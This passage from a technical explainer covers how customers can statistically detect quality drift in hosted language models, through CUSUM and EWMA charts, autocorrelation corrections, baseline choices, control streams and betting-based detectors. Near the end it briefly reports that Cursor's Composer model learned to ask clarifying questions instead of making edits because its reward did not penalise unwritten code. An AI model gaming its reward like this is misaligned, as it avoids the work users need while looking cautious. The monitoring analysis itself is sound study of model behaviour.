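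Rounding errors that depend on batch size may persist from one measurement to the next, because busy hours tend to follow one another. If batch sizes varied independently, the errors would only add independent noise. The effect on a pass rate is probably small, since rounding doesn't obviously favour wrong answers. Border inputs are more exposed, because tiny differences in their logits change which token the model outputs.

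Caching has a similar effect. A server that has recently processed the start of a prompt can reuse the stored results, which may change the order of the sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes varying answers at temperature zero in SGLang, a widely used serving program, to batching and this kind of cache. A monitor that repeats its prompts is especially likely to hit a cache. If a provider stored whole answers, the scores would repeat exactly and hide any change in the model. AI Stupid Level's *Public Benchmark Methodology* (2026), which describes a public tracker of model performance, reports that answers differed in length in 78.1% of 805 batches of repeated trials, so the providers were not always reusing stored answers.

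Routing creates dependence when a monitor's requests stay on one machine for days and then move to another, as they could have during Anthropic's "sticky" routing fault. The monitor itself can also create dependence. A stricter scoring script lowers every later score, so AI Stupid Level starts a new baseline whenever it changes anything that affects scores. Overlapping windows also create dependence. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored live endpoints, each hourly value of their statistic shared 47 of its 48 replies with the previous value.

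### Do scores follow the clock?

*Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (Tschisgale and Wulff, 2026) reports that scores rise and fall with the working day, as they would if load affected quality. Tschisgale and Wulff gave a pinned version of GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem ten times every three hours from August to October 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 1. They attribute 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages to daily and weekly cycles, with a combined swing of 0.139 from peak to trough. They found no long-term trend.

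The evidence is weaker than it sounds. Their spectrum covers about 87 frequencies, and they tested each one separately at the 5% level, so about four should pass by chance. Six passed, none at 24 hours. They explain the missing peak by supposing that the daily cycle changes shape over the week, which would put peaks near 21 and 28 hours. The observed peaks were at 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

Sampling noise also accounts for almost all of the variance, leaving hardly any for a cycle to explain. A single answer had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers should have a variance of $0.260^2/10 \approx 0.0068$. The six peaks have a combined power of 0.00139, and if that is 20.3% of the total, the averages had a variance of about 0.0069.

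*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found that correctness barely varied with the hour or the day of the week. It put the same questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through APIs and chat interfaces. Across 50,173 timed calls, the hour explained at most 0.11% of the variance in correctness for any model, after allowing for the question and the means of access. Fitting 23 extra hourly coefficients to about 7,000 answers per model could explain that much by chance. The day of the week explained at most 0.04%. The study is weaker evidence about slow variation, because most of its runs on a given benchmark lasted only a few days.

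Wang and colleagues also looked for differences between accounts, which sticky routing might cause. On a test of social bias, three ChatGPT accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, a spread that chance could produce. Accounts on the other services differed by about a point at most. With 600 answers per account, the check could have missed a difference of two points. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a much smaller test over five days, including a weekend, in which GPT-4.1 responded faster at the weekend but performed about equally well throughout.

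AI Stupid Level's records show much stronger dependence, though not a daily cycle. Across 31,352 hourly scores from 49 models, the standard deviation was 2.80 points for scores from the same day and 8.43 points for the daily medians. If hourly scores were independent, the daily medians of 24 scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. Taken at face value, the two measured figures imply a correlation of about 0.9 between scores from the same day, so 24 hourly scores give little more information than one.

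Nobody knows what causes the gap. The tracker's document describes the figures as descriptive and lists the mix of tasks, missing data, serial dependence, the providers' behaviour and changes in methodology as possible influences. The wording around the tasks also varies between batches by design, which could move all the scores in a batch together. Some of the between-day variation may come from real model updates, which a chart is supposed to detect. An analyst running another monitor should measure the correlation in its baseline period before trusting any textbook run length, rather than reuse the figure of 0.9.

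### How correlation shortens the run length

The simplest model of autocorrelation makes each score depend on the one before:

$$z_t = r z_{t-1} + e_t,$$

where the $e_t$ are independent and $r$, the first-order autocorrelation, lies between −1 and 1. Scores $j$ steps apart then have correlation $r^j$. If each score has variance 1, the variance of a sum of $n$ scores is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum_{t=1}^{n} z_t\right) = n + 2\sum_{j=1}^{n-1}(n-j)r^j.$$

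Dividing by $n$ and letting $n$ grow gives the long-run variance,

$$V = 1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} r^j = 1 + \frac{2r}{1-r} = \frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ this factor is 3, so the variance of a long sum of scores is three times what it would be if the scores were independent. A hundred such scores also estimate the baseline mean only as precisely as about 33 independent ones would.

A CUSUM is a sum, so $V$ matters more to it than the ordinary variance does. A rough estimate of the damage comes from dividing the allowance and threshold by $\sqrt V$ and using Siegmund's formula as before. For $k = 0.5$, $h = 5$ and $r = 0.5$, they become 0.289 and 2.89, and

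$$\text{ARL0} \approx \frac{e^{2.34} - 2.34 - 1}{2 \times 0.289^2} \approx 42.$$

That is about 22 times shorter than the 938 for independent scores, but it overstates the effect of correlation because the formula treats the rescaled steps as independent. In a correlated stream, the latest score is usually low when the sum restarts and high when it reaches the threshold, and that change takes time. For $r = 0.5$, the expected value of $e^{(S_t + z_t)/3}$ stays constant between restarts, so the calculation should follow $S_t + z_t$ rather than $S_t$ alone. An approximate correction gives an ARL0 of about 100, roughly nine times shorter than for independent scores.

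| Autocorrelation $r$ | Long-run variance $V$ | ARL0, rescaled formula | ARL0, with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 938 | 931 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 405 | about 480 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 202 | about 280 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 42 | about 100 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 100 baseline scores, nearly halves the ARL0. At 0.5, a two-sided chart updated daily would give about seven false alarms a year instead of fewer than one.

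Goldsmith and Whitfield showed that positive autocorrelation increases a CUSUM's false alarms and negative autocorrelation reduces them. In 1974, Johnson and Bagshaw proposed a formula for adjusting the ARL0 when scores follow the first-order model.

That model may be too simple for a hosted model's scores, which combine a slowly varying level with fresh sampling noise every day. *EWMA and CUSUM control charts in the presence of correlation*, a Virginia Tech thesis, computes run lengths for this kind of process. Suppose the level has a standard deviation of 2 points and a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, and sampling 100 questions adds noise of 4 points. The level supplies a fifth of the variance, so neighbouring scores have a correlation of only $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. The first-order formula would put $V$ at 1.44. But this correlation fades slowly, and the true factor is

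$$V = 1 + 2 \times 0.2 \times \frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 4.6.$$

An analyst who checks only the correlation between neighbouring days would miss most of the problem. Increasing the number of questions to 400 a day halves the sampling noise but lowers the long-run standard deviation only from 9.6 to 8.9 points.

### Wider limits and longer blocks

The most direct remedy is to estimate the long-run variance from the baseline and raise the threshold to match. Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2009) do this in *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* without assuming a normal distribution or a particular time-series model. They use a training set to estimate the long-run variance, which is the sum of the covariances at all lags. In an earlier conference paper, Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2008) found in extensive experiments that using an estimate did not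 make the chart seriously worse than using the exact value.

Raising the threshold to compensate for correlation slows detection. For $r = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5$, the threshold has to rise from 5 to about 11 to restore an ARL0 of roughly 930, which increases the average delay for a one-sigma shift from 10 measurements to about 24. No choice of limits can avoid this delay entirely, because correlated scores contain less information about the mean than independent ones.

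EWMA charts need the same kind of correction. Louw, Malela-Majika and colleagues (2026), in *Windowed Mean Drift Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Chart*, warn that on autocorrelated data an uncorrected EWMA either gives too many false alarms or misses real shifts that the correlation hides. Under the first-order model, autocorrelation multiplies the variance of the plotted average by

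$$\frac{1 + r(1-\lambda)}{1 - r(1-\lambda)}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$ this is 2.6, so limits that allow for it are about 1.6 times as wide.

Another remedy is to chart averages of the scores over blocks that don't overlap. With $r = 0.5$, neighbouring weekly averages of daily scores have a correlation of only about 0.12. Weekly blocks also remove any regular difference between weekdays and weekends. However, an alarm can come only at the end of a week, and a change on a Thursday affects only part of that week's average. Detecting a shift of one daily standard deviation takes between three and four weeks at a similar false-alarm rate, about as long as with the wider limits. For hourly scores like AI Stupid Level's, the obvious block is a day, but daily averages will still be correlated if the variation between days lasts several days.

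The analyst can also set the threshold $h$ by simulation, using a block bootstrap. This method draws blocks of consecutive scores at random and joins them into long artificial streams. It preserves the autocorrelation within each block, which the ordinary bootstrap destroys by drawing scores one at a time. The analyst runs the chart on many of these streams and raises $h$ until the average run length reaches the target.

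The joins still break some of the correlation. For $r = 0.5$, stretches of $L$ scores give a long-run variance of about $3 - 4/L$ instead of 3, which is 2.2 for five-day stretches and 2.8 for twenty-day ones. Longer stretches preserve more of the correlation, but a 100-day baseline contains only five separate stretches of twenty days, and the simulation can't reproduce variation that is absent from those five.

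All of these methods require the analyst to estimate a correlation. With 100 scores and a true $r$ of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.09. Estimates within two standard errors of the true value run from 0.33 to 0.67, and over that range $V$ varies between 2 and 5.

A change during the baseline looks like autocorrelation. If independent scores jump by one standard deviation halfway through, the correlation between consecutive scores over the whole baseline is about 0.2. An analyst who widens the limits to allow for this apparent autocorrelation will be slower to detect the next change. It is just as easy to mistake autocorrelation for a jump. The permutation test for a change point does not prevent this mistake, because shuffling the scores assumes that their order carries no information. Xie considers this assumption, called exchangeability, hard to justify for deployed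 language models.

### Charting the surprises

Instead of allowing for the correlation, an analyst can try to remove it. The analyst fits a time-series model to the baseline, uses it to predict each new score from the earlier ones, and charts the prediction errors, or residuals. For the first-order model, the residual is

$$e_t = z_t - r z_{t-1}.$$

If the fitted model is right, the residuals are independent and the ordinary run lengths apply again. Kuhn and colleagues mention a more general version, a "whitening filter" that turns dependent, normally distributed data into independent data before they enter the CUSUM.

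The trouble is that the prediction adapts to the shift. Suppose the mean moves by $d$. The first score after the change rises by $d$ while its prediction stays put, so the first residual moves by the full $d$. From then on, the previous score has risen too, and the prediction rises by $rd$. Each later residual moves by only

$$d - rd = (1-r)d.$$

The residuals' standard deviation is also smaller, at $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times that of the scores, which makes up for part of the loss. For $r = 0.5$ and a shift of one standard deviation in the scores, the first residual moves by 1.15 of its own standard deviations and each later one by 0.58. A Shewhart chart of the residuals would take about 127 measurements to detect this shift, compared with 44 for independent scores. At $r = 0.9$, the first residual moves by 2.3 standard deviations and the later ones by 0.23, so a chart that tests each point separately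 has a reasonable chance of detecting the shift at the first residual but very little at any later one.

A CUSUM of the residuals does better because it accumulates the small remaining shifts. In standard deviations, each of these is

$$\frac{(1-r)d}{\sqrt{1-r^2}} = d\sqrt{\frac{1-r}{1+r}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt V},$$

exactly the size of the shift after dividing the original scores by the long-run standard deviation. With $r = 0.5$ and an ARL0 of 938, the average delay for a one-sigma shift is about 23 measurements, practically the same as for the CUSUM with a raised threshold. The loss of power is therefore a cost of the autocorrelation more than of the residual method. Lu and Reynolds, who studied EWMA charts for autocorrelated processes in 1999, are a standard reference for choosing between original scores and residuals.

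The choice then depends on how much the analyst trusts the time-series model. Louw and colleagues describe a chart that uses the EWMA as the forecast, and report that it tends to give too many false alarms when the data don't fit the model. To reduce these, they ignore further signals for a set number of measurements after each alarm. This avoids repeated alarms from one change but doesn't prevent the first false one. For a customer with a few months of scores, wider limits or block averages seem safer because neither requires a correct forecast.

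### Subtracting a control stream

If something outside the model moves the scores, the customer can cancel the effect by using a second model as a control. The customer sends both models the same prompts at the same times, marks the answers with the same software, and charts the difference between the two scores. A stricter marking script, for example, would lower both scores and leave the difference roughly unchanged.

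Subtraction also brings in the control's own noise. If both streams have variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between them at the same moment is $\rho$, the difference has variance

$$2(1-\rho)\sigma^2.$$

Subtracting the control's score from the target's reduces the noise only if $\rho$ is above 0.5. At $\rho = 0.8$ the standard deviation falls by 37%, but at $\rho = 0.3$ it rises by 18%. Subtracting $\rho$ times the control's deviation from its mean is safer, because the resulting variance, $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$, never exceeds the original. But the customer has to estimate $\rho$ from the baseline, and the difference can still be autocorrelated if the target has slow variation of its own.

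A control endpoint at the same provider shares the servers' load and some of their faults with the monitored model, so the difference between the two would miss a fault that affected both equally. A control at a different provider avoids that problem but may receive its own updates. If the difference changes, the customer then needs a third stream to find out which model changed. AI Stupid Level similarly looks for a provider-wide cause only when several of a provider's models change together, and for a wider cause when models from different providers do. Its document adds that such correlations help locate a problem but don't establish its cause.

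An open-weight model on the customer's own machine is the cleanest control for faults in the test software. With the fixed-order arithmetic that Thinking Machines developed, and at temperature zero, such a model should give identical answers to identical prompts every day. If its score changes, the prompts, the marking script or the customer's setup must have changed. Because the score has no noise to subtract, the customer can simply check whether it has changed instead of taking differences. In He's test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the fixed-order version took 42 seconds to produce 1,000 answers, compared with 26 seconds for the standard software, a difference that hardly matters for 100 questions a day. But a local control can't detect the effects of load or routing at the provider.

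### The same questions every day

Asking the same questions every day removes the noise caused by daily differences in question difficulty. In the earlier 100-question example, this cut the standard deviation from 4 points to 2.2. Repeating the questions also creates a kind of dependence, since an unusually easy set raises every score. But it raises them all by the same amount, which the baseline mean already includes.

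A fixed set of questions becomes a problem when the model changes, because an update rarely affects every question equally and the chart measures only its effect on the chosen ones. Suppose a new version gets 10% of all possible questions wrong that the old one got right, and another 10% right that the old one got wrong, so overall accuracy is unchanged. The change in score on a single question is −1, 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.45$. The average change over 100 fixed questions therefore has a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Repeating the test does not average this out, because the questions stay the same.

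A typical draw would thus move the score by twice its daily standard deviation of 2.2 points, and a CUSUM would raise an alarm in about four days. The alarm would correctly indicate that the model had changed, but not that its general ability had risen or fallen. An update can also make the model worse overall without affecting its score on these 100 questions. Settling either case requires new questions rather than more days of data. A customer who wants to know whether quality fell should therefore follow an alarm with questions from outside the fixed set, ideally ones that both versions have answered. If the old version is no longer available, the customer needs to have collected its answers to those questions during the baseline period.

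## Can a chart catch slow drift if its baseline also moves?

A customer who can't wait for hundreds of baseline scores can start charting almost at once and keep updating the estimate of normal behaviour as new scores arrive. But after an undetected change, the new scores reflect it, so every update moves the baseline towards the changed behaviour. If the drift is slow enough, it can become part of the baseline.

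### Three ways to update a baseline

Douglas Hawkins proposed the self-starting CUSUM in 1987. It compares each new score with the mean $\bar x_n$ and standard deviation $s_n$ of all $n$ earlier scores. Bourazas (2024), in *A comparative study of self-starting CUSUM control charts for location shifts*, gives the steps for normally distributed data:

1. Standardize the new score with the estimates so far: $T_{n+1} = (x_{n+1} - \bar x_n)/s_n$.
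2. Correct for the uncertainty in those estimates:

$$U_{n+1} = \Phi^{-1}\left[F_{n-1}\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n+1}}\;T_{n+1}\right)\right].$$

3. Put $U_{n+1}$ into the ordinary CUSUM in place of $z_t$, then add the new score to the estimates.

Here $F_{n-1}$ is the cumulative distribution of Student's $t$ with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts that probability into a value on the standard normal scale. Suppose the first ten daily scores have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4, and the next score is 74. Then $T = -1.5$, but $U$ is only −1.32, because ten scores give only a rough estimate of the mean and standard deviation. After 100 scores with the same mean and standard deviation, $U$ would be −1.48.

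If the scores are independent and normal and nothing has changed, the $U$ values are independent and standard normal, so the usual thresholds give the intended ARL0 from the third score onwards. This removes the excess false alarms that estimation error causes on a chart with a fixed baseline.

Detection suffers instead. If the mean rises by $\delta$ after $n$ scores, then after $m$ more scores the running mean has risen by $\delta m/(n+m)$, and the gap between a new score and the baseline has shrunk to

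$$\delta\,\frac{n}{n+m}.$$

If a shift comes after only ten scores, ten more scores move the baseline halfway to the new mean. Bourazas simulated two-sided charts with an ARL0 of 370. When the mean shifted by half a standard deviation after ten scores, the self-starting CUSUM took between 289 and 332 further scores on average to signal, depending on the allowance, which is hardly sooner than a false alarm. With 100 earlier scores and $k = 0.25$, the delay was 46, compared with about 29 for a chart that uses the true mean and standard deviation. A Bayesian version of the chart did slightly better if it began with accurate prior information, but the advantage faded as data accumulated.

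The Page-Hinkley test is popular among machine-learning engineers, who use it to detect "concept drift", a change in the data that makes a model's predictions worse. It keeps a running total of deviations and subtracts the lowest value that the total has reached:

$$M_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}(x_i - \mu_0 - K), \qquad PH_t = M_t - \min_{0 \le i \le t} M_i.$$

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* that this is Page's CUSUM written differently. Whenever the total reaches a new low, the difference is zero, which is the same as restarting the sum. In practice, the two differ in $\mu_0$. Quality engineers use a target or a baseline estimate, while concept-drift software mostly uses the average of all observations so far, including the current one. Franck and colleagues think it more reasonable to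 leave the current one out, as self-starting charts do. Including it multiplies the $t$-th deviation by $(t-1)/t$, which is a 10% reduction at the tenth score and negligible later. AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* describes a running-mean version in live use on hosted models.

Franck and colleagues also find little discussion of the data's variability in the concept-drift literature, even though a detector's settings only make sense relative to the standard deviation. The Page-Hinkley detector in CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, has a default allowance of 0.005 and a default threshold of 50, both in the units of the data. If a customer feeds it a daily error rate that jumps from 0.20 to 0.24, the sum gains at most 0.035 a day and would take almost four years to reach 50. The running mean would absorb the jump long before that.

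Some versions add a forgetting factor, which gives old observations less weight. Franck and colleagues say it is unclear how this is meant to work. With daily scores, CapyMOA's default factor of 0.9999 would make almost no difference, since a year-old score would keep 96% of its weight.

A rolling baseline is the average of the last $w$ scores, perhaps 30 days' worth, so older scores have no effect on it. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) prove in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* that a Shewhart-type chart with such a baseline has only $w$ measurements in which to detect a lasting step. After that, the window contains only scores from after the change, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. They also explain why this applies to a CUSUM, which keeps only what it accumulated while the window was filling with post-change scores.

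For a step of one standard deviation and a 30-day window, the gap between the new mean and the rolling baseline starts at 1 and shrinks by one thirtieth a day. With $k = 0.5$, the CUSUM gains 0.5 on the first day, 0.47 on the second, and nothing from the sixteenth day on. Ignoring noise, it peaks at 4.0 and falls back to zero without reaching a threshold of 5. With a fixed baseline, the same CUSUM reaches 5 in ten days. For a step of two standard deviations, both take four days, so the rolling window adds little delay when changes are large and sudden.

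### One ramp through three baselines

The difference between the baselines is clearer under gradual drift. Suppose that, ignoring noise, a score's mean moves by $b = 0.01$ standard deviations a day. On the 100-question monitor, that is a loss of 0.04 percentage points a day, or 14.6 points a year. The CUSUM uses $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, and measures deviations in the direction of the drift.

With a fixed baseline, the gap after $t$ days is $0.01t$. It passes the allowance after day 50. From then on, the daily gains are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on, so $m$ days later the sum is

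$$0.01\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}.$$

This is 4.96 when $m = 31$ and 5.28 when $m = 32$, so the alarm comes on day 82 if the baseline is exact. A baseline error of 0.1 standard deviations, typical with 100 baseline scores, would move the alarm by ten days in either direction.

Now let the baseline be the mean of all earlier scores, and let the drift begin with the first of them. On day $t$, the earlier scores run from 0.01 to $0.01(t-1)$, and their average is $0.005t$. The gap is

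$$0.01t - 0.005t = 0.005t,$$

so the chart responds to only half the slope. The gap passes the allowance after day 100, and the sum $m$ days later is $0.005\,m(m+1)/2$. It reaches 5 when $m = 45$, on day 145.

For a 30-day window, the baseline averages scores that are between one and 30 days old. Their average age is 15.5 days, so the gap settles at

$$0.01 \times 15.5 = 0.155,$$

or about 0.16. It never grows beyond that, and since it is below the allowance, the sum stays at zero.

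| Baseline | Gap on day $t$ | Gap passes 0.5 | Alarm | Accuracy lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $0.01t$ | after day 50 | day 82 | 3.3 points |
| Mean of all earlier scores | $0.005t$ | after day 100 | day 145 | 5.8 points |
| Last 30 days | 0.155 once the window fills | never | none from the drift | 14.6 points after a year |

For a fixed baseline or a running mean, the alarm comes after roughly $k/g + \sqrt{2h/g}$ days, where $g$ is the daily growth of the gap. This comparison slightly disadvantages the running mean, because the fixed chart must have learned its baseline before the drift began. If both charts start with 100 days of stable data, the drift shifts the running mean more slowly, and its alarm comes about 100 days into the drift. The self-starting CUSUM would be somewhat slower than the plain running mean, because drift also inflates its estimate of the standard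 deviation. After 145 days of this ramp with no stable history, that estimate would be about 8% too large.

A 30-day window hides any drift slower than $0.5/15.5 \approx 0.032$ standard deviations a day, which is nearly 4 points of accuracy a month on the 100-question monitor. The gap from the slower ramp would exceed the allowance only if the window were at least 100 days long.

Noise changes the alarm dates but not the ranking. With a fixed baseline, chance highs would usually bring the alarm forward. With the rolling window, the constant gap of 0.155 acts like a small permanent shift. Siegmund's formula gives an average wait of about 270 days for an alarm with this gap, compared with 938 days without it. This estimate leaves out the error in the window's own mean, which causes further false alarms. After 270 days, the score would have moved by 2.7 standard deviations, but the alarm would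 look false because recent scores would be close to the baseline.

EWMA charts have the same problem. In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) compare an EWMA of a classifier's errors with the plain average of all its errors so far. The EWMA responds to a change faster than the plain average, so a wide gap between them signals a change. They designed the method mainly for abrupt changes. With their suggested $\lambda = 0.2$ and limits of three standard deviations, an EWMA lags four days behind a ramp and signals when it is 1.0 above the baseline. On the ramp above, it signals after 104 days with a fixed baseline and 209 with the running average.

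An analyst can avoid choosing a single baseline by testing the whole history. In *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) repeat a change-point test, like the one for checking a baseline, on all the data each time a score arrives. The test's thresholds rise over time to keep the chance of a false alarm constant.

On the ramp, the two halves of $t$ days of scores differ by $0.005t$, with a standard error of $2/\sqrt t$. The ratio of the difference to its standard error reaches 4, well above its usual range in a stable series, after about 137 days, about eight days before the running mean's alarm. The method also handles an old step better, because the evidence for the step stays in the record instead of fading. But it can't make up for a short history. If a half-sigma step comes after only ten scores, the expected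 ratio stays below $0.5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 1.6$, however many scores follow.

### Agents that are supposed to change

These results favour a fixed baseline, provided that normal behaviour is stable. Helm and colleagues studied a system whose normal behaviour changes, simulating groups of five language-model agents that asked each other questions and stored the answers in memory. Forty of the 50 questions had permanent answers, while the answers to the other ten changed from time to time. Agents that never replaced what they knew fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, so the group had to keep learning to stay accurate.

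Helm and colleagues reduced the behaviour of a whole group of agents to one number per time step and ran two Shewhart-type charts on it. One chart used fixed limits calculated from steps 100 to 300, and the other recalculated its limits from the previous 200 steps. As the agents went on learning, the number moved steadily away from the fixed limits, causing repeated false alarms, but stayed largely within the adaptive ones.

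Adaptive limits can miss harmful change if it is slow enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both accept all legitimate learning and detect all harmful drift.

The simulated agents had memories that changed with every conversation, whereas an ordinary hosted model keeps no such memory between requests. If a provider promises that a pinned name will always refer to the same model, the customer doesn't need to allow for legitimate learning, and any lasting shift warrants an alarm. An alias, or a product that the provider keeps retraining, is closer to the simulation. A chart with a fixed baseline would correctly raise an alarm when such a product changed, but would then keep raising it. The customer could set a new baseline after each confirmed update, which accepts the known change without accepting unknown ones.

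### What the scores alone can't settle

The difficulty goes deeper than the choice of chart. Write each score as

$$x_t = m_t + d_t + e_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the normal level, $d_t$ is drift and $e_t$ is noise. If both $m_t$ and $d_t$ may move slowly, then adding any slow curve to one and subtracting it from the other leaves every score the same. A three-point fall over three months could be three points of drift, or three points of normal movement, or some of each. More data would measure the fall more precisely but would not show how to divide it. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and the only way out is to bring in information from outside the score stream.

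One fixed reference is an archive of the endpoint's answers from the baseline period. A score depends on the marker as well as the model, and the marker may be another AI model that can also change. If the customer marks a sample of the archived answers again every month, any change in their marks must come from the marker. If the old answers keep their marks while new answers score lower, the endpoint's output has changed. The customer can also improve the marking method without starting a new baseline, by applying the new method to the archived answers.

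Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that an AI judge need not be perfect to compare old and new answers, because its biases cancel if they are the same for both, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Kaplan recommends first comparing two samples from the same model, which should show no difference, and then testing models with known amounts of induced drift. In his experiments on two open-weight models, fine-tuning on harmful medical advice shifted particular kinds of behaviour in ways that a single overall score would have missed. A customer who archives full answers can later score those kinds of behaviour separately.

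The archive becomes outdated if the right answers change, as they do for questions about current events, so the monitor should use only questions with permanent answers. The archive also can't show whether a change at the provider was a new model or ordinary variation in the serving system.

Measuring a locally held open-weight model alongside the endpoint as a control can also reveal faults in sending prompts or collecting answers, which re-scoring archived answers would miss. Neither method can separate gradual changes in the provider's servers from drift in the model.

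The remaining option is to assume a limit on normal movement. If the customer assumes that the normal level stays within 0.3 standard deviations of the baseline, raising the allowance from 0.5 to 0.8 keeps normal movement from causing more false alarms than the original chart was designed for. This delays the alarm on the ramp from day 82 to day 112. If the customer can assume only that the normal level moves by at most 0.004 standard deviations a day, the chart can subtract $0.004t$ from each deviation. The ramp's remaining slope of 0.006 then triggers an alarm on day 124, but drift slower than the limit would never trigger one.

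Estimating the limit on baseline movement from the same endpoint's history is circular, because that history may already contain drift. Records from many endpoints would be better evidence, and so would a provider's statement of what it changes. For a pinned model with permanent questions and an archive to check the marking, the sensible limit is close to zero, which means a fixed baseline. A second chart with a rolling window does no harm if the customer uses it only to look for sudden steps.

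### Do hosted models drift, or do they jump?

All this matters less if hosted models rarely drift, and much of what looks like drift may be sudden changes that averaging has smoothed out. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) gives a clear example. For 30 days in September and October 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations, through consumer chat services rather than APIs, to rate 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 twice a day. He measured drift as the average difference between ratings given $d$ days apart. For Mistral's chatbot, this rose steadily from 0.67 points at $d = 1$ to about 1.0 at $d = 25$.

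Most of that rise came from one event. On September 27, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service, and the chatbot's comments on the actions became about three times as long overnight. Its confidence fell by about a point and stayed down. The change came between day 14 and day 15, so only one of the 29 pairs of consecutive days spanned it. Half of the pairs ten days apart spanned it, as did all pairs 16 or more days apart. The average difference therefore rose smoothly with the gap between days, even though the service had changed only once.

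Mistral was moving accounts in phases from September 14. Averaging results over many accounts would have made the sudden change each user experienced look gradual.

For the other four configurations, the difference was only 0.06 to 0.14 points larger for days 25 apart than for consecutive days. That might be real drift, but temporary changes could explain some of it. Claude Opus 5 gave noticeably more neutral ratings on five of the first nine days and was back to normal from the tenth. Of the pairs of consecutive days, 21% combine an unusual day with an ordinary one, compared with 50% of the pairs 20 days apart, so this episode alone would make the average difference grow as the days get further apart. Claude Sonnet 5 also changed for six days and then changed back. Vasilyev could not determine the cause of either episode.

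*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost daily from July to November 2024. According to Vasilyev's summary, it found both gradual drift and abrupt steps, only some of which matched known updates. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared one model's behaviour in June and August under the same pinned name. One component of its bias had halved, while another had not changed. Measurements from two dates can't show whether such a change was sudden, which is one reason to follow that study's advice to record collection dates and repeat a set of reference questions.

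The log probability monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues can't settle the question either, although it covered 189 endpoints. Their rule flags only large differences between consecutive days, so it would never catch slow drift, and the 37 suspected changes they found had to be abrupt.

Real gradual drift is most likely where a provider retrains a model continually. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, a change of only 0.002 standard deviations per version would add up to the ramp of 0.01 a day. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of replies with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.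 A daily chart would have shown the steps between releases as a slope.

After an alarm, a customer can sometimes distinguish a staged rollout from real drift by looking at individual answers. During a rollout, a fraction $p$ of answers comes from the new version and the rest from the old one. If the two versions' averages differ by $D$, the variance of single answers temporarily rises by

$$p(1-p)D^2.$$

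If the old version writes 300 words on average and the new one 200, each with a standard deviation of 50, the standard deviation across all answers rises to 71 halfway through the rollout and returns to 50 when the rollout ends. If one model gradually shortened all its answers instead, the standard deviation could stay at 50 throughout. Checking the standard deviation doesn't separate these cases when each answer is only marked right or wrong, because the variance of such marks depends only on their average. The check also fails if the provider assigns whole accounts to one version, but then a customer with one account sees a single step, which a CUSUM detects much sooner than a gradual change.

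## Which methods give guarantees without a known distribution?

All the alarm limits so far depend on properties of the scores that the customer has to estimate, such as their distribution or autocorrelation. Some newer methods limit false alarms for any distribution of scores. Most of them treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The bets are fair only under certain conditions. These conditions are weaker than those of the textbook charts, but a hosted model can still violate them.

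### Betting on wrong answers

Suppose a customer gives each answer an error score $x_t$, from 0 for a correct answer to 1 for a wrong one, with values in between for partly correct answers. The expected error is normally at most $m = 0.20$. The customer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and multiplies it after every answer by

$$L_t = 1 + \lambda\left(\frac{x_t}{m} - 1\right), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

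Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, use this bet for scores with a known range. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the multiplier is $0.95 + 0.25x_t$, so a wrong answer ($x_t = 1$) raises the wealth by 20% and a correct one ($x_t = 0$) lowers it by 5%.

| Answer | Error score | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.075 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.47 |
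| 5 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.40 |

If the expected error is 0.20, the average multiplier is $0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.20 = 1$, so the bet is fair. If the expected error is lower, the customer loses money on average. Wealth can grow steadily only if the model's average error is above $m$.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this into a bound on false alarms:

$$P\left(W_t \ge \tfrac{1}{a} \text{ at any time}\right) \le a.$$

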